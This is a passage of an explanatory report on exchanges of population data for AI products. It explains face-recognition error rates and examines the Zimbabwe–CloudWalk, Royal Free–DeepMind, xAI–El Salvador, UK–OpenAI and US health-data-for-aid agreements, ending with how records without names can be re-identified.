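# Trading population data for AI systems, and who the resulting models work for

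## How face recognition makes errors, and what a trade in population data is

In March 2018 the government of Zimbabwe signed a partnership with CloudWalk Technology, a company in Guangzhou, to start a nationwide face-recognition programme, according to Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database*. Biometric Update's trade-press report *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* states that the Chinese side builds the infrastructure in return for access to voters' digitized faces.

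Population data means records that cover all or much of a country's people, or of the people who use some service, such as ID photographs, voter rolls or patient files. In a data-for-AI exchange, the supplier of an AI product or service receives access to such records in return. Money may be part of the exchange too. Whether the people in the records gain anything depends on what the recipient may do with the data, whether the software then makes fewer mistakes about them, and who ends up running it. These questions are easiest to study in face recognition, because testers have measured its errors group by group. The main tester is NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs suppliers' algorithms on large sets of government photographs.

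### Training, galleries and tests

A photograph from a voter roll can serve as training data, an example a model learns from. A developer feeds a neural network many photographs of many people and adjusts it until it can sort them by person. The photograph can instead go into a gallery, the stored faces that a system compares with a new face, or a tester can use it to measure how often a finished model errs.

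Only training changes the model, and more training data can reduce errors. A bigger gallery can increase them, even though the model stays the same. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, separated the two effects using photographs labelled male or female. When they raised the share of men in the training data, the models got better at identifying men. When they kept the model fixed and raised the share of men in the gallery, accuracy on men fell. They attribute this to models rarely confusing men with women, so each extra man in the gallery is one more candidate for a false match with a man, although extra photographs of people already in the gallery helped. So ten thousand new faces from one country could make a system more accurate for that country's people if used for training, or less accurate if added to the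 gallery.

Developers commonly split one collection at random into training and test sets. If the collection has too few women, the model learns to recognize women poorly, but the test gallery also has too few women, which makes them easier to identify. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that these two effects can partly cancel out, causing an auditor to underestimate the bias.

An agreement may grant one use without the others. A government could let a supplier load its ID photographs into a gallery but forbid training on them, and the supplier's model would then get no better or worse at telling those citizens apart. A supplier could also train on the photographs without ever searching them, and sell the improved model elsewhere. Testing does not require giving the supplier the photographs. NIST built a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people to compare search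 errors across groups. NIST's Patrick Grother lists "sequestered datasets" among the features of its benchmarks, meaning that suppliers send in software and NIST keeps the pictures.

Demographic coverage is how many of a group's people the training data contains and how varied their images are. Variety matters because the network has to learn that two different-looking photographs can show the same person. A voter roll with one portrait per voter is therefore probably poorly suited to training, though it makes a good gallery.

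### From a photograph to a match

Software first finds the face in an image. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents it, and a comparator takes two templates and returns a single number, the similarity score. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* divides the process this way, and the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) adds that the comparison step usually needs very little code. Making good templates is the difficult part, and it is the part that training affects. Once a network has learned to tell apart the people in its training data, developers use it to make templates of people who were not in that data.

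The system reports two faces as the same person when their score is above a set threshold. This threshold is normally set by the operator, the body that runs the system and acts on the output. Suppliers use different scales (0 to 1, 0 to 100, or 300 to 10,000), and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) cautions against reading a score as the probability of a match. A threshold that suits one version of an algorithm often does not suit the next.

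Two kinds of task use these scores. A one-to-one check compares a face with one stored face, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner. A one-to-many search compares a face with a whole gallery, as when police search driver's licence photographs for the person in a video still.

Testers describe one-to-one errors with two rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between images of different people that the system reports as a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that the system rejects.

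Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) but increases the false non-match rate (FNMR). Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of photographs that each show one person twice, and 1,000 pairs that each show two people. At a threshold of 0.50, 10 of the same-person pairs might score too low to pass and 20 of the two-person pairs might score high enough, so the FNMR is 1% and the FMR is 2%. With the same model and a threshold of 0.60, 40 same-person pairs might fail and only 3 two-person pairs pass, so the FNMR is 4% and the FMR is 0.3%. Any supplier can advertise a tiny FMR by accepting enough misses, so either rate is nearly useless without the other.

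An operator normally applies one threshold to everyone, since the system usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph. A demographic differential is a difference in an error rate between groups at the same threshold. If two unrelated women from one region tend to score higher against each other than two unrelated men from another, the women will have the higher FMR, however carefully the operator chose the threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures these differentials by setting each algorithm's threshold so that the overall FMR is 3 in 100,000, then computing the FMR for each group.

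According to NIST, too few images of a group in the training data can cause such a shift in scores, which is the technical case for wanting population data. The case is weaker for false non-matches, which depend heavily on photography, for instance on underexposed pictures of dark skin or a camera that nobody adjusted for a very tall person. Better lighting may reduce them more than additional training data would.

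An operator without new data can still protect the group with the most false matches by setting a single threshold high enough for that group, as NIST recommends, but the system will then miss more true matches for everybody. Training on new data is attractive because, if it works, it separates the scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs more widely, so the operator can reduce one error without increasing the other.

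### What happens in a search

A false match rate that looks negligible in a one-to-one check can lead to frequent false matches in a search. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) measures the share of searches for someone who is not in the gallery that still return a match.

Suppose that at one threshold group A has an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000 and group B has an FMR of 20 in 1,000,000. Now search for a person who is not in the gallery, where the gallery holds 50,000 people from that person's own group. One comparison correctly stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. All 50,000 stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^50,000. The chance of at least one false match is whatever remains:

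FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^50,000

For group A this comes to about 5%, and for group B about 63%. The same formula with other gallery sizes gives the following.

| People in the gallery | Group A (1 in 1,000,000) | Group B (20 in 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 2,500 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

A gallery of 2,500 is as risky for group B as a gallery of 50,000 is for group A. The ratio between the groups' rates shrinks as the gallery grows, from 20 to 1 at the top of the table to less than 2 to 1 at the bottom, because no rate can exceed 100%. Quoting only the ratio would therefore make the largest gallery look the fairest.

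The number of false alarms also grows with the number of people scanned. In an example from NIST, a casino keeps a gallery of 500 known cheats and uses an algorithm with an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000. One innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off a false alarm, so with 10,000 visitors a day, staff have to look into five innocent people a day.

The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that a search works as many one-to-one comparisons followed by a sort. Most algorithms do this, but NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* reports that "a significant minority" do not. Some adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery, and some replace the list of templates with a searchable index. With some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly flat as the gallery grows, and the gaps between groups also narrow. The 63% could be far too high for such a system, and only a direct test of its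 searches would show whether it is.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which cannot be quite right, because every comparison in a search uses the same photograph. If a few faces resemble many others, false matches cluster in a few searches, and the share of searches with at least one false match is lower than the formula predicts. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, checked the formula against real searches, using photographs of about 13,000 people and a widely used open-source algorithm. The formula somewhat overestimated the FPIR, but it very closely predicted the ratio between the rates for men and women, which matters most for comparing groups.

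Real galleries mix groups, and the formula extends to them. For a person from group i, multiply together the chances of avoiding a false match with the members of every group j, where n_j is the number of people from group j in the gallery:

FPIR_i = 1 − ∏_j (1 − FMR_ij)^(n_j)

NIST gives a simplified example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, an FMR of 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10,000,000 between men, and no false matches between the sexes. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery has an 18% chance of a false match, against 0.8% for a man. Drozdowski and colleagues tested an algorithm whose FMR was almost four times as high for women as for men, but men had the higher FPIR when the gallery was 90% male. A group can therefore face more false matches because its FMR is high or because it is heavily enrolled, and both may well be true of the same people in a police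 gallery of booking photographs.

All of this assumes good photographs and a threshold that suits them. Police often have neither, and cannot know beforehand whether the person they want is in the gallery. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) fixed a threshold using clear booking photographs of Black men, then degraded the search images. As quality fell, the share of enrolled people the system correctly reported as enrolled dropped below 2%, while it still rejected nearly everyone who was not enrolled. They suggest dropping the threshold, running ten separately trained networks and accepting a match only when all ten rank the same person first. When the ten agreed, the match was correct at least 97% of the time. On the worst images, however, they agreed for only about 28% to 46% of enrolled people, depending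 on the gallery. All ten networks learned from the same training set, so a group missing from it would presumably be missing for all of them.

Many investigators use a cruder method that has no threshold. NPL (2025), a report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory on a search system from the supplier Idemia, treats the number of top matches returned and the threshold as separate settings. An operator who sets only the number gets, say, the eight most similar faces every time. If the person sought is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is always 100%, and someone has to clear eight innocent people.

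Larger galleries make it harder for people to tell a person from a look-alike, because they supply closer look-alikes. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, had 104 students learn a face and then view six photographs, as a witness would. In some lineups the "suspect" was an innocent person whom an algorithm had picked from a gallery as the closest look-alike. Students chose this person in 8% of lineups when the gallery held 500 images, 9% when it held 5,000 and 20% when it held 24,000. Size may not explain the whole jump, because the largest gallery came from a later release of the photographs and the researchers had to replace two of the six suspects when they tested it. Still, the look-alikes' similarity scores rose with gallery size as expected, and police galleries hold tens of millions of images. Since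 2026, Indiana law has barred police from putting a person found by face recognition in a lineup unless other evidence also points to that person.

### Whom a model works for

A model can be accurate about a population and still fail to benefit it, or be used against it. Whom a model works for depends on five questions: who chose its objective, who holds the trained model, who sets the threshold and the list of people sought, who sees the output, and who answers for errors. Here are typical answers for a phone that its owner unlocks by face and for a police camera that scans passers-by, though particular phones and police forces will differ.

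| | Phone | Police camera |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the objective? | The maker: admit the owner, keep others out | The police or a ministry: find listed people in a crowd |
| Who holds the trained model? | The maker, with a copy on the phone | The supplier, with the police running a copy or buying a service |
| Who sets the threshold and the list? | The maker sets the threshold; the owner enrols the one face | The police, often taking the threshold from the supplier |
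| Who sees the output? | The owner | Officers, and rarely the passer-by |
| Who answers for errors? | The maker, to a customer who can switch the feature off | The police, as far as local law makes them |

The phone's owner controls little of this. The maker chose the objective, trained the model and fixed the threshold. The phone still serves its owner because the list contains only one face, which the owner added and can remove. The passer-by has no comparable control over any of the five answers.

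A threshold set by the supplier deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. NIST notes that suppliers often calibrate thresholds on internal trials, and the people in those trials may differ from the population where the camera is used. If the local population has a higher FMR than the people in the trials, false alarms will be more common than the police expect, even if the contract was carried out properly.

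Who is harmed by a false match also depends on the use. In one of NIST's examples, a pharmacy checks identity before handing over prescription drugs, and a false match lets a fraudster through, which harms some pharmacists. At an aircraft gate, a false match harms the airline. When a stadium uses a watchlist, almost nobody in the crowd is on the list, and false matches harm bystanders.

Suppose a data-for-AI exchange succeeds, and training on group B's photographs cuts that group's FMR from 20 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Phone owners in group B benefit because a stranger from the same group is less likely to be able to unlock their phones. Passers-by in group B also benefit at first, because their chance of a false alert against a gallery of 50,000 people from their own group falls from 63% to 5%. But the operator may decide that the more accurate system can handle a longer list. If the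 gallery grows to 1,000,000 people from group B, the chance of a false alert returns to 63%, and twenty times as many people from the group are on file. Whether those people are robbery suspects or everyone who ever registered to vote depends on the operator and on any limits set by the agreement or the country's law, not on the training data.

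## Agreements that exchange people's data for an AI product

Most of what people repeat about CloudWalk's agreement with Zimbabwe comes from one newspaper interview, which the newspaper has since taken down. The date, the parties and the services CloudWalk promised are fairly clear, but what Zimbabwe promised in return is much less so. Accounts of Zimbabwe's side grew more definite over the years, though no one produced a contract.

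### What Zimbabwe and CloudWalk agreed in 2018

Senior Zimbabwean officials attended a signing ceremony at CloudWalk's headquarters in Guangzhou on 26 March 2018, according to a report published two days later by Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service. *Chinese tech revolution comes to Zim* (Masau, 2019), an article in the Zimbabwean newspaper The Herald, instead ties the signing to President Emmerson Mnangagwa's state visit to China in April, and Travers's *Algorithmic Coloniality?* at one point puts it in May. Unless the parties signed twice, the March date must be right, because Yicai reported the ceremony before April.

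The city government of Guangzhou recommended CloudWalk for the work, according to Identity Week, a trade publication. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* calls the document a "strategic cooperation framework agreement". Such agreements usually name areas of cooperation and leave quantities, prices and duties to later contracts, which may be one reason descriptions of this one vary so much.

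Zimbabwe was to receive face recognition from CloudWalk for a financial services network and for security at airports, railway stations and bus stations, plus help setting up a national face database. RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe* reports that CloudWalk itself named financial services and security in a 12 April statement to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The help with the database was part of what Zimbabwe would receive, not its payment, and does not show whether CloudWalk could train on the faces.

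The best evidence that CloudWalk expected data for itself is an interview that the company's Yao Zhiqiang gave to the Global Times. Quartz and Masau call Yao the chief executive, while Identity Week calls Yao the strategic director of CloudWalk's research and development centre in Chongqing, a more specific title that is probably correct. Yao said that technology for Asian faces differs considerably from technology for black faces, "not only in terms of color, but also facial bones and features", and that extending the software would require sufficient data. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*, a May 2018 summary of the interview, reports that CloudWalk was training on data it had collected itself while it waited for a database from Zimbabwe's government. An election due later that year had slowed the project, but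 Yao expected it to advance as Zimbabwe built cameras and networks.

So CloudWalk wanted African faces for training and expected the government to provide some. The interview does not show that Zimbabwe was trading the faces for technology, that the agreement obliged it to send them, or that CloudWalk could reuse them in products for other customers. Those claims come from commentators. Quartz wrote that Harare would share millions of faces, and compared the arrangement to Africa's past exports of raw materials on poor terms. Gwagwa and Garbe, in *Exporting Repression?*, wrote that Beijing "touted" a win-win in which Chinese companies train their algorithms on Africans and Zimbabwe gets tools to monitor its people. Hussein, in *Win-Win or Win Lose?*, treats the exchange of face data for surveillance technology as an established term of the agreement. But "win-win" is a stock phrase of China's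 Belt and Road programme, as Hussein explains, and Chinese officials also apply it to ports and railways, so the explanation of what each side wins here seems to be the commentators' own.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury later made the firmest claim. In *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021), a notice restricting American investment in CloudWalk and seven other companies, it stated that the agreement required Zimbabwe to send images from its surveillance network to CloudWalk's offices in China, to improve the software's recognition of people by skin pigmentation. The notice cites no document. The Atlantic, a US magazine, had made much the same claim in September 2020, in a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes: the agreement required Harare to send images of its inhabitants to CloudWalk's Chinese offices. Outsiders can't tell whether the Treasury had its own intelligence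 or relied on the magazine, so the two claims can't be counted as independent confirmation.

These accounts also disagree about which faces Zimbabwe was supposed to send. The interview mentioned a government database, the Treasury described pictures from surveillance cameras, and by 2022 Biometric Update was writing about registered voters. The difference affects what CloudWalk could have gained. Voter portraits would probably have helped little with training, because there is only one per person. Surveillance cameras record many views of each passer-by but no names, so a developer first has to work out which pictures show the same person, and any mistakes become errors in the training data.

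Another problem with the voter-roll version is that Zimbabwe's electoral commission chose Ipsidy, not CloudWalk, to supply its fingerprint-matching system. The commission collected voters' photographs and fingerprints before the July 2018 election, and Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* discusses that registration drive alongside the CloudWalk deal. The government could still have copied the photographs for CloudWalk, but neither the timing nor the commission's choice of supplier is evidence that it did.

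### Whether CloudWalk received the faces

Travers makes the strongest case that Zimbabwe gave CloudWalk its people's biometric data. The study draws on documents, and on interviews and surveys of ten Zimbabwean professionals, including lawyers, engineers and surveillance researchers, from February and March 2023. One of them, a data-protection professional, said Zimbabwe was to turn over biometric data so that CloudWalk could train on African faces. Another, who researches surveillance, said this had been speculation but evidence was now emerging that CloudWalk used the data. Travers concludes that domestic and foreign media have confirmed the handover of huge amounts of data.

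The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The first informant described the terms of the deal, and the second referred to evidence without producing it. One of the media reports that Travers cites dates from 2018, when CloudWalk was still waiting for the database. Travers also reads the interview as showing that CloudWalk was already applying deep learning to data from Zimbabwe, which conflicts with Biometric Update's summary of the same interview. In a 2022 publication, Musodza and colleagues suggest that the arrangement stalled after Zimbabwe's government asked CloudWalk for a discount, a quite different outcome from the one Travers reports.

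The government's request for a discount implies that it was not paying only in data. But Christopher Mutsvangwa, an adviser to Mnangagwa and a former ambassador to China, told Masau in 2019 that CloudWalk had donated face-recognition terminals to Zimbabwe. The terminals may have been a gift while the larger system had a price, or the gift may have been meant to win the larger order. The public evidence is consistent with either explanation.

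Zheng's *Capturing the Face* (2026) traces the claim of a transfer mainly to Yao's interview, which now survives only in the Wayback Machine. Zheng found that CloudWalk has since said little about what became of any data or how it trained the software, and that its publicity has moved to other selling points, such as recognizing people who wear masks. Zheng thinks the company was probably avoiding privacy complaints in Zimbabwe and pressure from Washington. That is plausible, but a company whose project had collapsed would also stop talking about it, so the silence is weak evidence for a transfer. Zheng nonetheless writes that the agreement led to mass collection of Zimbabweans' data, relying on Chinese press reports from 2018.

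In June 2022 Biometric Update, a trade publication that had followed the project from the start, ran a headline announcing that CloudWalk had Zimbabweans' face biometrics. But the article said only that the company was "getting nearer" to a database of registered voters, so it was still describing the transfer as in the future four years after the signing.

No contract text has come to light either. MISA Zimbabwe's *Digest* (2018), from a media-freedom organisation in Harare, reported in May that details of the agreements Mnangagwa's delegation signed in China were "sketchy" and that the public knew about the CloudWalk agreement through the Global Times. Travers's informants were still complaining of secrecy five years later, and Travers adds that the government concluded the deal without public consultation or parliamentary approval. The transfer may have happened, but the accounts give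 no date, no number of images and no named official who saw it happen, and they would probably look the same if CloudWalk had not received any files.

CloudWalk had other ways to get better at recognising dark-skinned faces. It was collecting its own photographs. Quartz reported that the company had already adjusted its equipment with three-dimensional light, a technique that projects a pattern onto the face and measures the face's shape from how the pattern bends. Zheng points out that such a sensor records depth instead of colour, so it should be less sensitive to skin tone. The technique needs a special camera close to the face, so it suits a border terminal but can't be used on an old passport photograph.

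Transsion, the Chinese company behind the Tecno phones that dominate several African markets, pursued the same goal without any known agreement with a government. In 2018 it launched phones with face unlock and a camera tuned for dark skin. Little is known about how it got its training data. Zheng recounts an employee's report that the company sent photographs of its own mixed-race staff to headquarters, because pictures from inside the firm raised no consent issues. Transsion has more recently worked with the University of Leeds to measure how different skin tones reflect light. A supplier that wants better demographic coverage can pay volunteers or photograph its staff, but a government can provide data on many more people, who cannot easily refuse.

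### What Zimbabwe had by 2026

Mutsvangwa said in October 2019 that workers were installing CloudWalk's terminals at all of Zimbabwe's border posts to speed up passenger processing. That is the most concrete claim about equipment from this agreement. It is hard to trace further because Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, had also donated face-recognition technology. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe to use Hikvision facial recognition technology for border control* reports that the government confirmed plans to put Hikvision's system at border posts, other points of entry and airports. Mutsvangwa signed the Hikvision memorandum too. Public documents don't show whose software a face-recognition camera at a Zimbabwean border ran in 2020.

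Other projects went ahead with other suppliers. Travers describes a smart-city scheme in the eastern town of Mutare, launched in January 2020, and a national data centre in Harare, which Mnangagwa opened in February 2021 with help from the Chinese government. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei reportedly supplied much of the underlying network. Officials planned to link the centre to databases across the state, including identity records with photographs. If they have done so, Zimbabwe has its national gallery of faces, though CloudWalk's part in it is unknown.

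Zimbabwe was installing more cameras in 2026. *Police roll out smart traffic system at 20 Harare spots* (Gatsi, 2026) describes AI cameras that detect traffic offences so that police can fine drivers, with other cities to follow. CITE, a news outlet in Matabeleland, reports in *Zim's AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns* that Harare, Bulawayo, Mutare and Victoria Falls have cameras capable of face recognition. It attributes them to Chinese suppliers without naming one. Courteney Mukoyi, who founded the Justice Court Foundation, told CITE that questions remained unresolved about the terms of the government's agreements with those suppliers, how the data is stored and who can access it. Eight years after the ceremony in Guangzhou, nothing published connected these cameras to the data clause in the CloudWalk agreement.

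### Hospital records for a free app

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital trust, agreed to give DeepMind, Google's AI company, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them for Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians when a patient's blood tests suggest acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. New Scientist magazine obtained the agreement and published it in April 2016, and the trust and DeepMind replaced it with a fuller contract that November.

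Streams contained no model trained on the patients' records, although an AI company built it. Its alerts came from a fixed formula that the NHS had already adopted, which compares a patient's latest level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, with earlier levels. DeepMind needed the records to test and run the app. The 2015 agreement barred Google from using them elsewhere in its business and obliged DeepMind to delete its copy when the agreement ended. DeepMind kept its software, and in the early years it did not charge the trust for the service. It mostly gained experience of working inside hospitals and a product it could offer to other trusts. When DeepMind did train a model to predict kidney injury, it used records of American veterans, who were overwhelmingly men.

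In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act when it gave DeepMind the records to test the app's safety before doctors relied on it. The regulator concluded that the trust had not told patients enough about this use of their records and that they would not reasonably have expected it. It was also not persuaded that a safety test needed 1.6 million records. It did not fine the trust, but required it to establish a proper legal basis for future work, complete a privacy assessment and commission an outside audit. The finding was against the trust rather than DeepMind because the hospital legally controlled the records and the company processed them on its behalf.

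The Royal Free broke the law even though its arrangement involved no AI training and prohibited most other uses of patients' records. Limits on training protect patients from one thing a company might do with their records, but they do not determine whether the hospital should have shared the records.

### Chatbots for schools and ministries

With general-purpose chatbots, the product comes before the data. The company has already trained its model, mostly on text from elsewhere, and receives data from the new country as people use the service. On 11 December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the government of El Salvador announced that they would bring Grok, xAI's chatbot, to more than 5,000 public schools over two years, as a tutor for more than a million pupils. They also planned to jointly develop datasets and methods for using AI in classrooms.

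xAI keeps the model, since the schools only use a service that it runs. The announcement left open the price, the ownership of the joint datasets, and whether xAI may train on what pupils type. That last point would decide whether this counts as a data-for-AI exchange at all. A million children's questions, mistakes and corrections would cover most of a generation in one small country. They could help a developer build a better tutor for Salvadoran children, and they would be just as useful for a tutor the company sells elsewhere. If the contract forbids training on them, El Salvador is an ordinary customer or the recipient of a gift.

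The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with its competitor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that July. OpenAI's memorandum proposes finding uses for its models in public services such as justice and education, investing in computing infrastructure, and sharing technical information about safety with the government. It is voluntary and not legally binding, sets no price, and does not give OpenAI any collection of citizens' records. The campaign group Foxglove still objected, calling the text hopelessly vague and pointing out that government data would be very valuable to OpenAI for training.

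Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) describes Consult, a program that civil servants built to sort the public's replies to government consultations. It is one example of how people's data might reach a model under such an arrangement, because it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has to read the replies to sort them. This processing does not itself train the model, and OpenAI's standard terms for business customers exclude their data from training unless the customer agrees otherwise. According to Privacy International, officials at Britain's technology department call such partnerships "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to expand a tool instead of using it as sold. The label matters because a public purchase normally comes with a price, a competition and a published notice that outsiders can check.

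The table compares the four arrangements using the five questions about whom a model works for. Where the parties have published nothing, it gives the most likely answer and marks it as such.

| | Zimbabwe and CloudWalk | Royal Free and DeepMind | El Salvador and xAI | United Kingdom and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the objective? | The government and CloudWalk: security, travel and payments | The trust and DeepMind: faster treatment of kidney injury | xAI designed a general chatbot; the government chose tutoring | OpenAI designed general models; departments choose the tasks |
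| Who holds the trained model? | Probably CloudWalk, with copies on equipment in Zimbabwe | No trained model; DeepMind held the software | xAI | OpenAI |
| Who sets the threshold and the list of people? | Unpublished; probably state agencies, with CloudWalk's default threshold | The NHS formula sets the threshold; the hospital's patients are the list | No match threshold; xAI limits what Grok answers, and the state picks the schools | No match threshold; departments decide whose documents go in |
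| Who sees the output? | Probably border and security officials | Clinicians | Pupils and teachers | Civil servants |
| Who answers for errors? | Unpublished | The trust, to patients and the regulator | Unpublished | The department that uses the tool |

Zimbabwe's column has the most gaps, and it is the only one where an error could lead police to detain someone. In London, a regulator could demand the contract and question the hospital, but Zimbabwe had no data-protection law when it signed. It has since passed one, but a lawyer among Travers's informants doubts that the state would enforce it against Chinese companies.

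### What a case report can establish

A contract shows who may train on the data, who must delete it and who pays, and an interview such as Yao's is good evidence of what CloudWalk wanted. Neither shows whether the software came to make fewer mistakes about Zimbabweans. Even if CloudWalk's false match rate for African faces had fallen by half after 2018, the Zimbabwean data might not be the cause, because in the same years the company was collecting its own photographs and using new sensors, and face recognition was improving across the industry. Isolating the data's effect would require training the same model with and without those faces, then testing both versions on Zimbabweans whose pictures appeared in neither training set. CloudWalk could have run that experiment if the database ever arrived, but it has published no such result.

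## Agreements that exchange access to health data for aid

The Royal Free gave DeepMind hospital records and received an app. Since late 2025 the United States has been negotiating for access to whole countries' health data in exchange for aid such as HIV drugs, mosquito nets and health workers' pay.

In the first half of 2025 the US government dismantled USAID, its main foreign-aid agency, while withdrawing from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN body through which countries share news of outbreaks. On 18 September 2025 it published the America First Global Health Strategy, which replaces much of the old aid with five-year agreements between the US and individual governments. According to *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), a tracker by the US health-policy research organisation KFF, US funding declines between 2026 and 2030 while the other government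 spends more. The US also asked for access to national health data systems and for samples of dangerous pathogens.

These agreements are not data-for-AI exchanges in the strict sense, because the governments receive no AI product. Many commentators still believe the data will be used to train American companies' models, and the published terms make it possible to test that belief.

### Sums and signatories

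Reported totals vary partly because some include the recipient's own money. In January 2026, SciDev.Net's *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power* (2026) put Uganda's agreement at $2.3 billion, while other reports say $1.7 billion. The higher figure includes Uganda's contribution. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the governments of the United States and Uganda, the US plans to spend $1.72 billion and Uganda an additional $577 million.

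Total reported funding under the agreements has also grown. In March 2026, the State Department reported $20.4 billion, including $12.6 billion from the United States, in *Forging Health Partnerships Under The Trump Administration’s America First Global Health Strategy*. By October, Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* listed at least $26.7 billion across 35 agreements, with recipients paying roughly 40%. KFF warns that it is often unclear whether a recipient's share is new money or includes existing spending.

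Eighteen countries had signed US health agreements by 26 February 2026, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Zambia and Zimbabwe Back Away From ‘Prescriptive’ US Health Deals*, and 32 had signed by 6 May, according to the French research institute IRIS. Zambia became the 36th signatory on 8 October, according to *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen.

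These billions are less than the United States used to give. Public Citizen calculated in August 2026 that annual US funding to 18 of the countries will be 59% below its earlier level by 2030. Planned funding for Uganda falls from $411 million in 2026 to $255 million in 2030. Governments were accepting new conditions for less money, though many of them would otherwise have lost all of it.

### What Uganda and Kenya agreed to share

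An agreement can consist of a main memorandum, a data-sharing agreement and a specimen-sharing agreement for pathogens. The State Department has published several of the main memoranda and some of the specimen-sharing agreements, but none of the data-sharing agreements. According to Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026), the department posted five of the memoranda in March 2026 and took them down within days. Kenya's health ministry published its data-sharing agreement, and ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, obtained Uganda's and described it in June 2026.

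The US proposed 25 years of data sharing in its template, although the funding lasts at most five. Most governments whose terms are known negotiated this down to seven or ten years, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Administration Global Health Agreements*. Uganda agreed to seven, which under the memorandum covers five years of funding plus two for final reports to Congress.

During those seven years, US officials and their contractors get direct, real-time access to nine Ugandan health data systems, through logins "or other secure access mechanisms". ProPublica reports that the nine include the central repository of health information, laboratory data, data from community health workers and the system that manages electronic medical records. The data Uganda shares through them is supposed to be aggregated into counts and rates, with personal identifiers removed. The stated uses are delivering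 health care and auditing it.

Sensitive personal data may be sent to the United States only if the patients consent, there is an international public health emergency, and no other way of providing the information would be timely and accurate. Both countries' laws apply. If someone gains unauthorised access, the US government must promptly tell Uganda, and the two countries then assess the breach together.

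Uganda promises to share counts, but it opens systems that hold patient files. This can be safe if each login shows only a dashboard of totals, but not if an account can open the files themselves. The account permissions therefore matter as much as the promise, and neither government has published them.

Audits are a second route to the data. The memorandum commits Uganda to provide "any data access, on-site access, or other information needed" to check its health statistics, with three working days' notice, or none for spot checks at up to 5% of facilities. Verifying that 1.4 million people receive HIV treatment presumably requires comparing some totals with patient files. Other audits check that US money did not pay for abortions, and Human Rights Watch considers these audits especially intrusive. The memorandum calls for all data activities to comply with Uganda's data-protection law,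 but it states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

Kenya signed its data-sharing agreement, also for seven years, on 8 December 2025, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* (2025). Its legal protections look stronger. Kenya owns the data, and Kenyan law prevails where the two countries' laws conflict, according to the legal researcher Shirley Genga in JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026). But Kenya will withhold individual-level data only "to the maximum extent practical", according to a clause quoted in African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026).

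Neither Kenya nor the United States can amend or end their health agreement without the other's written consent, which Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya* counts as a safeguard. But the rule could equally prevent Kenya from stopping its data sharing unless Washington agrees. Kenya's courts have had more influence in practice. They suspended the agreement in December 2025 and let it proceed in May 2026 while the case continued.

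### How records without names can identify people

Deleting the names from a set of records does not make it anonymous if the remaining details can identify individuals. Suppose a file lists each patient's birth date, sex and diagnosis, and someone else has a list with names, birth dates and sexes, such as a voter roll. Matching the two lists puts a name on every record whose combination of details belongs to only one person.

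In a district of 40,000 people, with ages spread evenly from 0 to 60, there are about 21,900 possible birth dates, and so 43,800 combinations of birth date and sex. The chance that none of the other 39,999 people share a particular person's combination is

(1 − 1/43,800)^39,999 ≈ 40%

If the file also shows which of ten equally busy clinics the patient uses, and the person matching records knows this too, there are 438,000 combinations and the chance rises to 91%. Real populations have more young people than old, which lowers these figures somewhat, but the date of one hospital visit would raise them again.

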